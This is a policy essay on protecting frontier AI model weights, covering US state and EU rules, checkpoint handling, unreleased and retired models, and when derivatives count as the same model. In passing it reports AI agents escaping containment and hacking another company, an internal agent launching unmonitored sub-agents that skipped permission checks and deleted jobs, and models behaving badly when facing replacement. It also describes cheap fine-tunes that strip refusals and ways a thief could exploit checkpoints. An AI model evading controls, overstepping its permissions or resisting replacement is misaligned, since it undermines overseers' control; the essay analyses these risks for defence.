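New York and Illinois followed the approach of California's SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the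 same time and later also requires independent audits.

The amendments changed New York's approach to weights. The bill that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. The amended version is a framework law modelled on California's SB 53, which does not name a class of attacker and lets developers decide which attackers to protect against.

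### Which thefts developers must report

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a covered model and nobody is hurt, at least for now.

Under the EU Code, the developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it or reasonably suspecting it. The Code counts "exfiltration" of weights as such a breach and defines the term to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if the intruder doesn't take them. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

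It would be hard to argue that the definition excludes ordinary theft, because it explicitly mentions unauthorised actors as well as models that copy themselves. The wording is still awkward for theft, since it refers to breaches that the "involvement" of a model led to, and a stolen model is the target. The exemption for weaker versions applies only to the security commitment, not the incident commitment, so a developer might have to report the theft of a checkpoint that it had no duty to register. The report must identify the model involved and the chain of events, but it need not specify which copy the intruder reached.

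In California, the developer would not have to report the theft, because SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but according to the National Law Review, only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

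The injury condition largely defeats the purpose of reporting thefts. The authorities could do most in the days after a theft, before anyone has used the model to cause harm. After an injury, the developer has to connect it to the stolen weights, although it can't observe what the thief does with them. A developer could voluntarily report a theft earlier, but this would do some damage to its reputation.

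Brandon Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI agents had escaped containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The incident wasn't a theft of OpenAI's weights, so it is only indirect evidence of how the law would treat one, but a quiet theft could go unreported for a similar reason.

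New York's original bill would have covered theft, inadvertent release or unauthorised access if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The amended act has a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, but it probably adopted California's injury condition along with most of its other definitions. If so, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not trigger the deadline. Illinois started from the same template, so the same is probably true there.

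The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends broader incident reporting. It also proposes that the state set baseline standards itself, with independent verification at all stages of training, development and deployment. Depending on how the rules are drafted, they could put checkpoints under state supervision before a model is finished. These recommendations do not change current duties.

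### The 10²⁶ threshold

SB 53's duties concern "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models (broadly trained models adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed models below this threshold, so a dangerous model trained with less computation is not covered.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total computing power includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the resulting model's total is 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If an update then adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total reaches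 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model, though the old one still isn't.

This rule covers derivatives well. A helpful-only version that branches off from a model above the threshold is counted with that model's whole total, however little compute its own training used. The rule is less clear about checkpoints. A checkpoint from halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations has used only 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold, so it is arguable whether that checkpoint is a frontier model. The company already counts as a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who has begun a training run and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

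In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the operations were counted as California requires, those models are outside SB 53's definition, and the law's provisions on securing weights and reporting their theft do not apply to them.

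The main uncertainty is how Anthropic counted training compute. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This matches part of California's rule but doesn't settle how Anthropic counts a new model that continues from an older one. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably do extend earlier pretraining runs. If Anthropic counted only the newest stretch of training, three stretches of 4 × 10²⁵ would each fall below the threshold, even though their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds it. Kaplan's statement more naturally reads as covering all the training that went into each model, in which case the conclusion holds.

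The law would still apply to Anthropic. "Most" allows exceptions, and Nesov considers the statement consistent with the larger Fable and Mythos models exceeding the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But its framework has to cover only its frontier models, so protection for the others would depend on Anthropic's own policy and on the EU rules, whose threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but is not a frontier model in California. New York and Illinois probably count operations the same way California does, although New York's original bill also covered some distilled models.

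The EU exemption and the California threshold both leave out more models as the technology advances, but California's is harder to justify. The Code's security commitment stops applying to a version once the public can download something better, but a model can fall outside SB 53 while nothing comparable is publicly available, because its developer found a way to train it with less compute. Kaplan credits such algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, so the problem is likely to get worse while the threshold stays fixed.

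By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but now the department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing the law, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions still facing the state.

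The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders can't currently verify this. Someone relying on those estimates could have believed that SB 53 protected the weights of a model it did not cover.

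## Checkpoints from training, unreleased models and retired models

A model's weights exist for months before its release and often for years after its developer withdraws the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports mainly concern models in use, while the EU Code applies until a developer securely deletes the weights.

### Why training runs save so many checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints during training mainly because hardware fails. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on operating a training cluster, says that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours. After each interruption, training resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, calculates that with a save every 30 minutes, one failure on Meta's cluster would waste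 4,096 processor-hours on average (16,384 processors for a quarter of an hour). Over the whole run, such losses could cost up to $15 million.

Saving can also interrupt training, so it's possible to save too often. If each save takes *s* minutes and failures come every *m* minutes on average, a run that saves every *t* minutes loses about *s*/*t* of its time to saving and *t*/(2*m*) to repeated work. The total is lowest when *t* = √(2*sm*). For a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is 19 minutes. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors would have a failure every half hour, which would shorten the best interval to about 8 minutes.

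Smaller clusters fail less often, so they can save checkpoints less often. Lablup counted 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or one every two and a half hours, on a 504-processor cluster that was training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. At the standard 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would take up 1.4 TB, and all 523 would fill about a third of the cluster's storage. For a model with one trillion parameters, saving 14 TB every half hour would produce 672 TB a day, so a developer would have to delete most of the checkpoints.

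Checkpointing systems can store and delete checkpoints automatically. The system in *TierCheck* keeps recent checkpoints close to the processors, uses remote storage as a fallback in case a whole rack fails, and deletes old checkpoints to limit the space they use. One save can therefore produce several copies, most of them short-lived.

Developers keep some checkpoints for longer so that they can undo mistakes. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic accidentally taught it to carry out bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report. Anthropic said, in an explanation quoted by thezvi, that it restarted training from before the faulty data, which requires an earlier checkpoint. Researchers also use old checkpoints for experiments. For example, Anthropic created another set of weights to protect when it trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward,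 to see how that behaviour would generalise.

Checkpoints also move very fast inside a cluster. When training restarted, Lablup's cluster read from storage at an average of about 150 GB per second, 21.5% of its 700 GB per second maximum. At that speed, a 1.4 TB checkpoint loads in about ten seconds. Slowing this traffic would slow training, so limits on outgoing data have to apply at the cluster's boundary.

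### What a thief gets at 80% or 95% of training

Most frontier developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints, but some open projects do. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models with 154 checkpoints each, most of them evenly spaced over 143,000 training steps. The Allen Institute for AI has published hundreds of checkpoints from its OLMo models.

Models improve more slowly as training goes on. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to their Chinchilla experiments. In this formula, the part of a model's prediction error that more data can remove is proportional to *D*^−0.28, where *D* is the number of training tokens. The table applies the formula to the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

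The table also shows how long the field would take to make up the missing training. It assumes that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows ninefold per year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration in its current policy. At that rate, the field makes up the last 20% of a run in ln(1.25)/ln(9) years, or 37 days. The last column assumes that the full run costs $200 million.

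| Share of training completed | Estimated extra prediction error (largest Pythia model) | Lag behind the final model | Cost of finishing the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.6% | 115 days | $100 million |
| 80% | 0.8% | 37 days | $40 million |
| 95% | 0.2% | 9 days | $10 million |

These estimates somewhat overstate how good stolen checkpoints are, because developers often save their best data for the end. The Allen Institute used selected data for the last few per cent of OLMo 2's training tokens, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from about a quarter to about two thirds. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report for the open one-trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, describes a similar approach. Ling-1T was trained on 20 trillion tokens of general data, then on 750 billion tokens that taught it to handle long documents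 and reason step by step. That last stage was 3.6% of the total, so a thief who took a checkpoint 95% of the way through training would miss all of it.

The thief could run a similar stage with other data for a small fraction of the whole run's cost. They would also have to train the model to act as an assistant, because a pretraining checkpoint hasn't had that training, but it would have few or no refusals to remove.

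Towards the end of a run, developers also usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A checkpoint from before the rate is lowered performs worse than the formula predicts. Ling's developers got the same benefit without lowering the rate, by averaging the weights of several late checkpoints. In an equal average of four consecutive checkpoints, the changes made between the first and second are present in three of the four, so they count for 3/4. The next changes count for 2/4 and the last for 1/4, much as if the learning rate had fallen in steps. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that models averaged this way scored one to two points higher on average than models trained with the usual method.

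Averaging checkpoints takes almost no computing power, so a thief could do it too. A series of checkpoints can therefore be more useful to a thief than any one of them, although a thief usually gains little from a second copy. This is a reason not to keep long runs of consecutive checkpoints in one place.

A checkpoint saved 95% of the way through training should have the same protection as the final model, and so should one saved at 80%, unless the developer can show that the remaining training matters for dangerous capabilities. General benchmarks wouldn't show this, because late training can improve some skills far more than others.

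### When protection starts

When the level of protection depends on a capability test, the number of dangerous checkpoints left under weaker rules depends on how often the developer tests.

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements from post-training. A developer that followed only the compute rule could test a quarter of the way through a training run and not again until the end, because compute increases fourfold between those points. A 90-day run that saved a checkpoint every half hour would produce 4,320 checkpoints. If the model became dangerous 60% of the way through, 1,728 of them would come after that point and before the final test, although the developer would probably have deleted most of them.

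A safety margin can close this gap. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold buffer: a model should pass only if its effective compute could grow sixfold without the model reaching the threshold. Since the next test was due after a fourfold increase, the model couldn't reach the threshold before then if the tests were accurate. But in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure from the policy. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the time limit from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

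Version 3.4 has no testing interval based on compute. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it also has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start at the determination, so they don't limit how long a dangerous checkpoint can go untested.

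Frequent tests could still miss a capability. A raw checkpoint may do badly because nobody has trained it to use the capabilities it has. Anthropic also found that some of its own evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

A developer can instead protect the whole training run in advance. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had started implementing ASL-3 controls because it expected that models due soon might require them, although its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The stronger controls could therefore apply to Claude Opus 4 without a test first showing that it needed them. Anthropic has not published the date the controls took effect, but it said in October 2024 that many of its planned security measures were already in place, so the checkpoints of Opus 4 probably had some of that protection.

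A clearer rule would set the security level before training starts, based on the most capable model the run could plausibly produce, and apply it to everything the run saves. If tests then showed that the model was harmless, the developer could relax the controls, and researchers would only have gone through some unnecessary approvals. That is a small harm compared with the theft of a dangerous checkpoint, which can't be undone. Moving old checkpoints behind stronger controls after a bad test result is still worth doing, but it doesn't protect any that were already stolen.

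### Models that are never released

Some of the most capable models are never released as products. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes two such models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

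How far Model 2 leads Mythos 5 depends on the measure. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to find the causes of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solves reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress.

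Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release. It did not say how many there are or how long it keeps them. Its policy requires Risk Reports to cover some internally deployed models, including any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. An exploratory version that Anthropic tests and shelves doesn't have to appear in a report, even if its weights are as dangerous as those of Model 2.

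thezvi objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions, which are not meant to stop states that target the company, even though the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's position is that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently keep out the strongest attackers. That is a reason not to single out Anthropic, but it doesn't make Model 2 safer.

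An unreleased model needs fewer copies than a commercial one because it has no customers to serve. But outsiders can't query it or distill it through a public API, so they have to break into the company to get its capabilities. Anthropic expects that closing off other routes, for example by checking customers more strictly, will make stealing weights more attractive, and those routes are already closed to an attacker who wants Model 2 in particular.

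Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before general internal use and first deployed it in a limited way, in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release, and thezvi notes that most or all of the evidence in such reviews comes from older checkpoints. Testing takes time, and training continues in the meantime. But if Anthropic considers an older checkpoint similar enough to the new model to judge the new model's risks, that checkpoint should also be worth stealing.

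Internal models also work on the company's own systems, where their mistakes can be hard to trace. The August report describes an agent that an employee set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were not monitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The public accounts don't mention weights, but the incident shows that software already inside a sensitive cluster can escape the controls the company relies on.

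### Keeping or deleting retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic reasoned that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, that some users value older models, and that researchers can still learn from them. It added, more speculatively, that the models might have morally relevant interests. Anthropic called the promise a low-cost first step, since storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it available to customers. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and it was the first model to go through the full process.

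Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights should cover Model 2 because of its heavy internal use, but not training checkpoints or exploratory versions that staff hardly used. Anthropic did not explain how it would store the weights. One offline copy with a backup would keep the promise, so Anthropic would not have to leave old weights on research servers.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi welcomed the commitment, which he said went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the same decision, describes it as a good precedent but expresses doubt that it does much directly for model welfare.

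Häggström raises the security objection in *On model weight preservation*. He imagines a model so dangerous that Anthropic has to shut it down quickly, and argues that keeping its weights could be unacceptably reckless because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. He thinks Anthropic should then break its promise to keep the weights.

Häggström's objection is strong for a model withdrawn because it is dangerous, but developers retire most models because better ones have replaced them. Keeping a replaced model gives thieves more time to steal it. At the invented 0.1% annual risk used earlier, the chance of theft over 20 years is about 2%. But the weights also become less useful to a thief as downloadable models improve. An explicit exception for models withdrawn on safety grounds would answer his objection and keep the promise for nearly every other model.

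Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where the data is, so the data can stay on the drive until something else overwrites it. A developer can avoid this problem by storing weights only in encrypted form and destroying the key, which makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, even a forgotten backup. This method fails if someone kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

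An outside inspector can check that a drive no longer holds the weights by filling it with random data and then reading all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so the drive then has no room left for the weights. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure. The inspector must know the drive's full capacity, including the hidden spare space on solid-state drives. If the spare space equaled 7% of a 30 TB drive's listed capacity, it could hide 2.1 TB, enough for four copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. The inspector would then have to test the spare space too or watch someone destroy the drive. Neither erasing nor destroying a drive rules out a copy on another drive that the inspector doesn't know about.

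Developers could also encrypt old weights and split the key into five shares, any three of which restore it. If separate people or institutions held the shares, nobody could decrypt the weights alone, and a thief would need the encrypted file and three shares. If the model later proved too dangerous to keep, destroying any three shares would make the file permanently unreadable, provided nobody had copied the shares or kept the whole key.

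## When a fine-tuned or quantized version is still the same model

A promise to guard or delete a model is worth little if a slightly altered version escapes it. Developers make altered versions all the time, by rounding the weights, training them further or averaging them with another model's. The EU Code lets the meaning of "model" depend on context, and most developers' policies leave the word undefined. A rule about "the model" therefore needs a test for which versions it covers. There are five plausible candidates:

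1. Descent: someone made the version from the protected weights.
2. Compute: the change took only a small share of the computing power that went into the original.
3. Distance: the numbers in the two files are close to each other.
4. Capability: the version can do about the same things.
5. Recovery: someone who holds the version could get the protected weights back from it.

### Reasons for each test, and cases that break it

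Descent from the protected weights is the easiest test for a developer to apply, because the developer knows which weights it is copying or training and doesn't have to measure anything. A version made from those weights also starts with all the capabilities that their training produced. But a version passes this test no matter how much its weights have changed. A copy with so much random noise added that it produces only gibberish would still descend from the original.

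A rule based on descent can also be too narrow if it starts from the finished product. A helpful-only version and the product on sale may both be trained from the same pretraining checkpoint, so neither descends from the other. The rule has to start from the earliest weights worth protecting.

The compute test uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for how much the person making the change has contributed. Developers already track computation, and a percentage sets a clear limit, but the test can give odd results. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 3 × 10²⁵, half as much, on reinforcement learning. Under a limit of one third, the finished product would count as a different model from its own pretraining checkpoint, although a thief who took the product would have nearly everything pretraining achieved.

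An inspector who has both files can measure distance without running either model or trusting anyone's account of its history. The usual measure treats each file as a long list of numbers, *W* for the original and *W′* for the version, and calculates

distance = ‖*W′* − *W*‖ / ‖*W*‖

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares. Take four weights, 0.32, −0.58, 0.07 and 0.44, and round them to 0.3, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. The squared differences add up to 0.0033 and the squared originals to 0.6373, so the distance is √(0.0033/0.6373), or about 7%.

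Someone can defeat this measure by reordering the units inside a layer. These units have no fixed order, so shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match produces a network with exactly the same outputs. If the weights are roughly independent and centred on zero, the distance between the original and the shuffled copy is about √2, or 141%, which is also the typical distance between two unrelated models of the same size and scale. An inspector would have to undo the shuffling before using this measure to tell whether two models are related.

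Companies guard weights because of what a thief could do with them, so capability is the test of sameness closest to that purpose. But it would treat two equally capable models as the same model even if different companies had trained them independently. Each company should protect its own weights, but it has no control over the other's.

The recovery test covers copies that the other tests miss, such as an encrypted file, which doesn't run and looks like random data but can be turned back into the model by anyone with the key. Read strictly, however, the test would exclude quantized copies, the most widely distributed kind, because rounding makes it impossible to restore the exact original. A weight stored as 0.3, for example, could have been anything from 0.25 to 0.35. A thief doesn't need the exact original, so the test works better if it covers any copy from which the holder could get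 something that performs about as well as the protected weights, at a small fraction of the cost of training them.

### A 4-bit copy

Quantization reduces capability less than the loss of precision might suggest. In 2024, Kurtic and colleagues ran more than half a million evaluations of quantized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy, another lost 1–3%, and storing the weights at 4 bits did about as well as 8-bit quantization. In a 2026 paper on weight theft, Brown, Rivera and colleagues reported compressing models 16- to 100-fold with only small losses, provided the attacker can accept slow decompression.

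A 4-bit copy is plainly the same model by descent, compute and capability, but less clearly so by distance. Rounding weights with a bell-shaped distribution to 16 evenly spaced levels gives a distance of about 11%, even with the best possible spacing, while a light fine-tune often moves the weights by less than 1%. An inspector who relied on distance would conclude that the fine-tuned model was closer to the original than the 4-bit copy was, even though the fine-tuned model might behave very differently from the original and the 4-bit copy almost identically.

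### Fine-tunes that remove refusals or add a specialty

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general capabilities. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, $200 buys 100 hours, roughly 1/17,000 of the approximately 1.7 million hours Meta had spent training the model.

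Even when a model's weights are private, customers may be able to remove its safety training if the developer lets them fine-tune it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for under 20 cents, using the company's fine-tuning service. That model is old, but Google DeepMind warned about removable safeguards in 2025.

Under all five tests, a version without refusals is the same model, provided that the capability test does not treat a refusal as a lack of capability. This is the right result for theft, because a thief who takes the ordinary version can remove its refusals at almost no cost. It would be a poor way to decide who should pay for the damage if a stranger removed the refusals and a third person used the result.

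A specialised fine-tune is harder to classify. Suppose further training on biology lowers a model's general score from 90 to 75 but raises its score on dangerous biology from 60 to 80. The fine-tune is still linked to the original by descent and recovery. It would count as a different, weaker model on a general capability test, even though it is more dangerous than the original. The test therefore has to compare each dangerous field separately, as with the virology checkpoint under the EU Code. A derivative may even need stronger protection than the original, in which case treating it as "the same model" would protect it too little.

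### Adapters and merges

Many developers don't store a fine-tuned model as a complete set of weights. They leave the original alone and save the changes in a small file called an adapter. In the most common design, known as LoRA, a large table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns gets a correction made from two thin tables:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The correction takes 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 16,384 and *r* = 16, that is about 0.2% of the original. At the same ratio, an adapter for a model with one trillion parameters would take up about 4 GB, compared with 2 TB for the full weights.

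An adapter does nothing by itself, and the original weights can't be worked out from it. A register of complete models would probably leave it out. But anyone who has the base model, or can download it, needs only the 4 GB adapter to get the fine-tuned model. If the base is public and the adapter adds a dangerous skill, the adapter is the only part left to protect. A register should link each adapter to its base, because whether a file is dangerous depends on which other files a thief could combine it with.

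Several fine-tuned versions can also expose a private base model. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in 2024 that a handful of LoRA versions of one model, with the adapters already merged into the weights, can be enough to reconstruct the base model very accurately. They did this for a version of Mistral's language model, among others. A developer that guards its base model closely may therefore still expose it by protecting the fine-tuned versions less carefully.

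Merging combines the weights of two models, usually two fine-tuned versions of the same base, in a weighted average:

*M* = *αP* + (1 − *α*)*Q*

If *P* is protected and *Q* is public, anyone who has the merged model *M* and knows the proportions can solve for *P*. In an equal merge, *P* = 2*M* − *Q*. Solving for *P* multiplies the rounding errors in *M* by 1/*α*, where *α* is *P*'s share of the merge. The method therefore works well for an equal merge stored at high precision and badly for a heavily quantized merge in which *P*'s share was only 10%.

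Merges also reveal a problem with the idea of sameness. A merge takes almost no compute, so under the compute test *M* is the same model as both *P* and *Q*. That would make *P* and *Q* the same model, which they may not be. A rule against theft can avoid this paradox by replacing the test of identity with a test of whether *M* would give a thief what is valuable in *P*.

The table applies the tests to each example. A modification counts as small if it took less than a third of the compute used to train the original model or changed the weights by less than 5% (an invented limit).

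| Version | Descent | Compute | Distance | Capability | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit copy | Same | Same | Different | Nearly the same | A working equivalent |
| Adapter without its base | Unclear | Same | Can't be compared | None on its own | No |
| Equal merge with a public model | Same as both | Same as both | Depends on the models | Depends on the models | Yes, using the public model |
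| Fine-tune without refusals | Same | Same | Usually the same | Same, if refusals don't count | A working equivalent |
| Specialised fine-tune | Same | Usually the same | Usually the same | Stronger in one field, weaker in others | Mostly |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Same | Same | Same | Different when tested with safeguards | Yes |

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the last row, share one set of weights and differ only in their safeguards and access rules. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

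When the first pair of models came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Fable's safeguards send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards were active in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A customer who believes they are using Fable 5 may therefore get an answer from a different set of weights.

Performance can be a misleading test of whether two copies are the same model, because a filter can change the results without changing the weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, users insisted it had become less intelligent. Outside testing found the same weights as before, with a filter passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's results for the 5.1 versions, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of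 command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Fable and Mythos count as one model when the concern is weight theft, because a thief who copied the weights from a server that handles only Fable traffic would also have Mythos. Extra security on the Mythos servers would therefore achieve little unless the Fable servers had it too. Limiting Mythos to verified organisations restricts who can query it but doesn't change who can access the weights.

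The US government briefly treated the two products differently under the law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies not to assume that the order affected only products named Mythos, because the underlying model was the same.

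On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which names only that model. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. For four days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the safer version, Fable 5, remained unavailable. This difference makes sense for query access, because the exemption depended on who the users were, but applied to stored weights it would have given the same file two legal statuses.

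### How SB 1047 defined a derivative

California's SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained one of the most detailed legal answers to when a modified model is still the same model. It defined "covered models" as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It also defined "covered model derivatives", which the law firm Pillsbury lists as unmodified copies, copies changed after training without fine-tuning, fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software.

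These categories cover most of the hard cases. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Rounding the weights doesn't require additional training, so a 4-bit copy belongs with the changes other than fine-tuning. A merged model probably does too. A base model running with an adapter is either a fine-tuned copy or a copy combined with other software, but the adapter on its own isn't a copy.

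The bill also limited how much fine-tuning a derivative could have. Foley (2024) gives the limit in the July 2024 version as 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A model fine-tuned with at least that much compute became a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it became responsible for it. Pillsbury adds that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. On a plain reading, once computing became cheap enough, someone could have reached the compute limit for less than $10 million and produced a version that was neither a derivative nor a covered model.

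An earlier draft of the bill set the limit at 25% of the compute used to train the original. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi wanted the bill to clarify that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pretraining. The definition in the Assembly's analysis seems broad enough to include such training, because it covers any additional data.

SB 1047 applied the concept of derivatives to security as well as liability. It would have required developers to protect covered models, and any derivatives under their control, against unauthorised access. Since the duty covered only derivatives they controlled, developers would not have had to guard copies on other people's computers, which they could not secure.

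### The European one-third rule

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), whether a modified model counts as the same model depends on who modifies it. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), explains that anything the original provider develops from a large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after the model goes on the market. This includes fine-tuning and work that others do on the provider's behalf. Further training by the provider therefore doesn't create a new model, however much compute it uses.

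This in effect treats all versions that come from the same pretraining run as the same model, so it covers both a helpful-only version and the product on sale, even if neither was made from the other. It also avoids counting the finished product as a different model from its own checkpoint.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Orrick says the company's duties then cover only the modification. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

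The limits in the two jurisdictions look similar for a model at California's threshold but diverge for larger ones:

| Limit on compute for the change | Original trained with 10²⁶ operations | Original trained with 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, earlier draft (25%) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| SB 1047, later version (fixed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| EU guidelines (one third) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

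A company that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the larger model would have exceeded California's compute limit but stayed far below the European one.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so Slaughter and May explain that the guidelines include a fallback for modifiers who can't know or estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is one third of the 10²⁵-operation threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the original model was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier who knew this could use 15 times as much compute as one relying on the fallback before becoming a provider.

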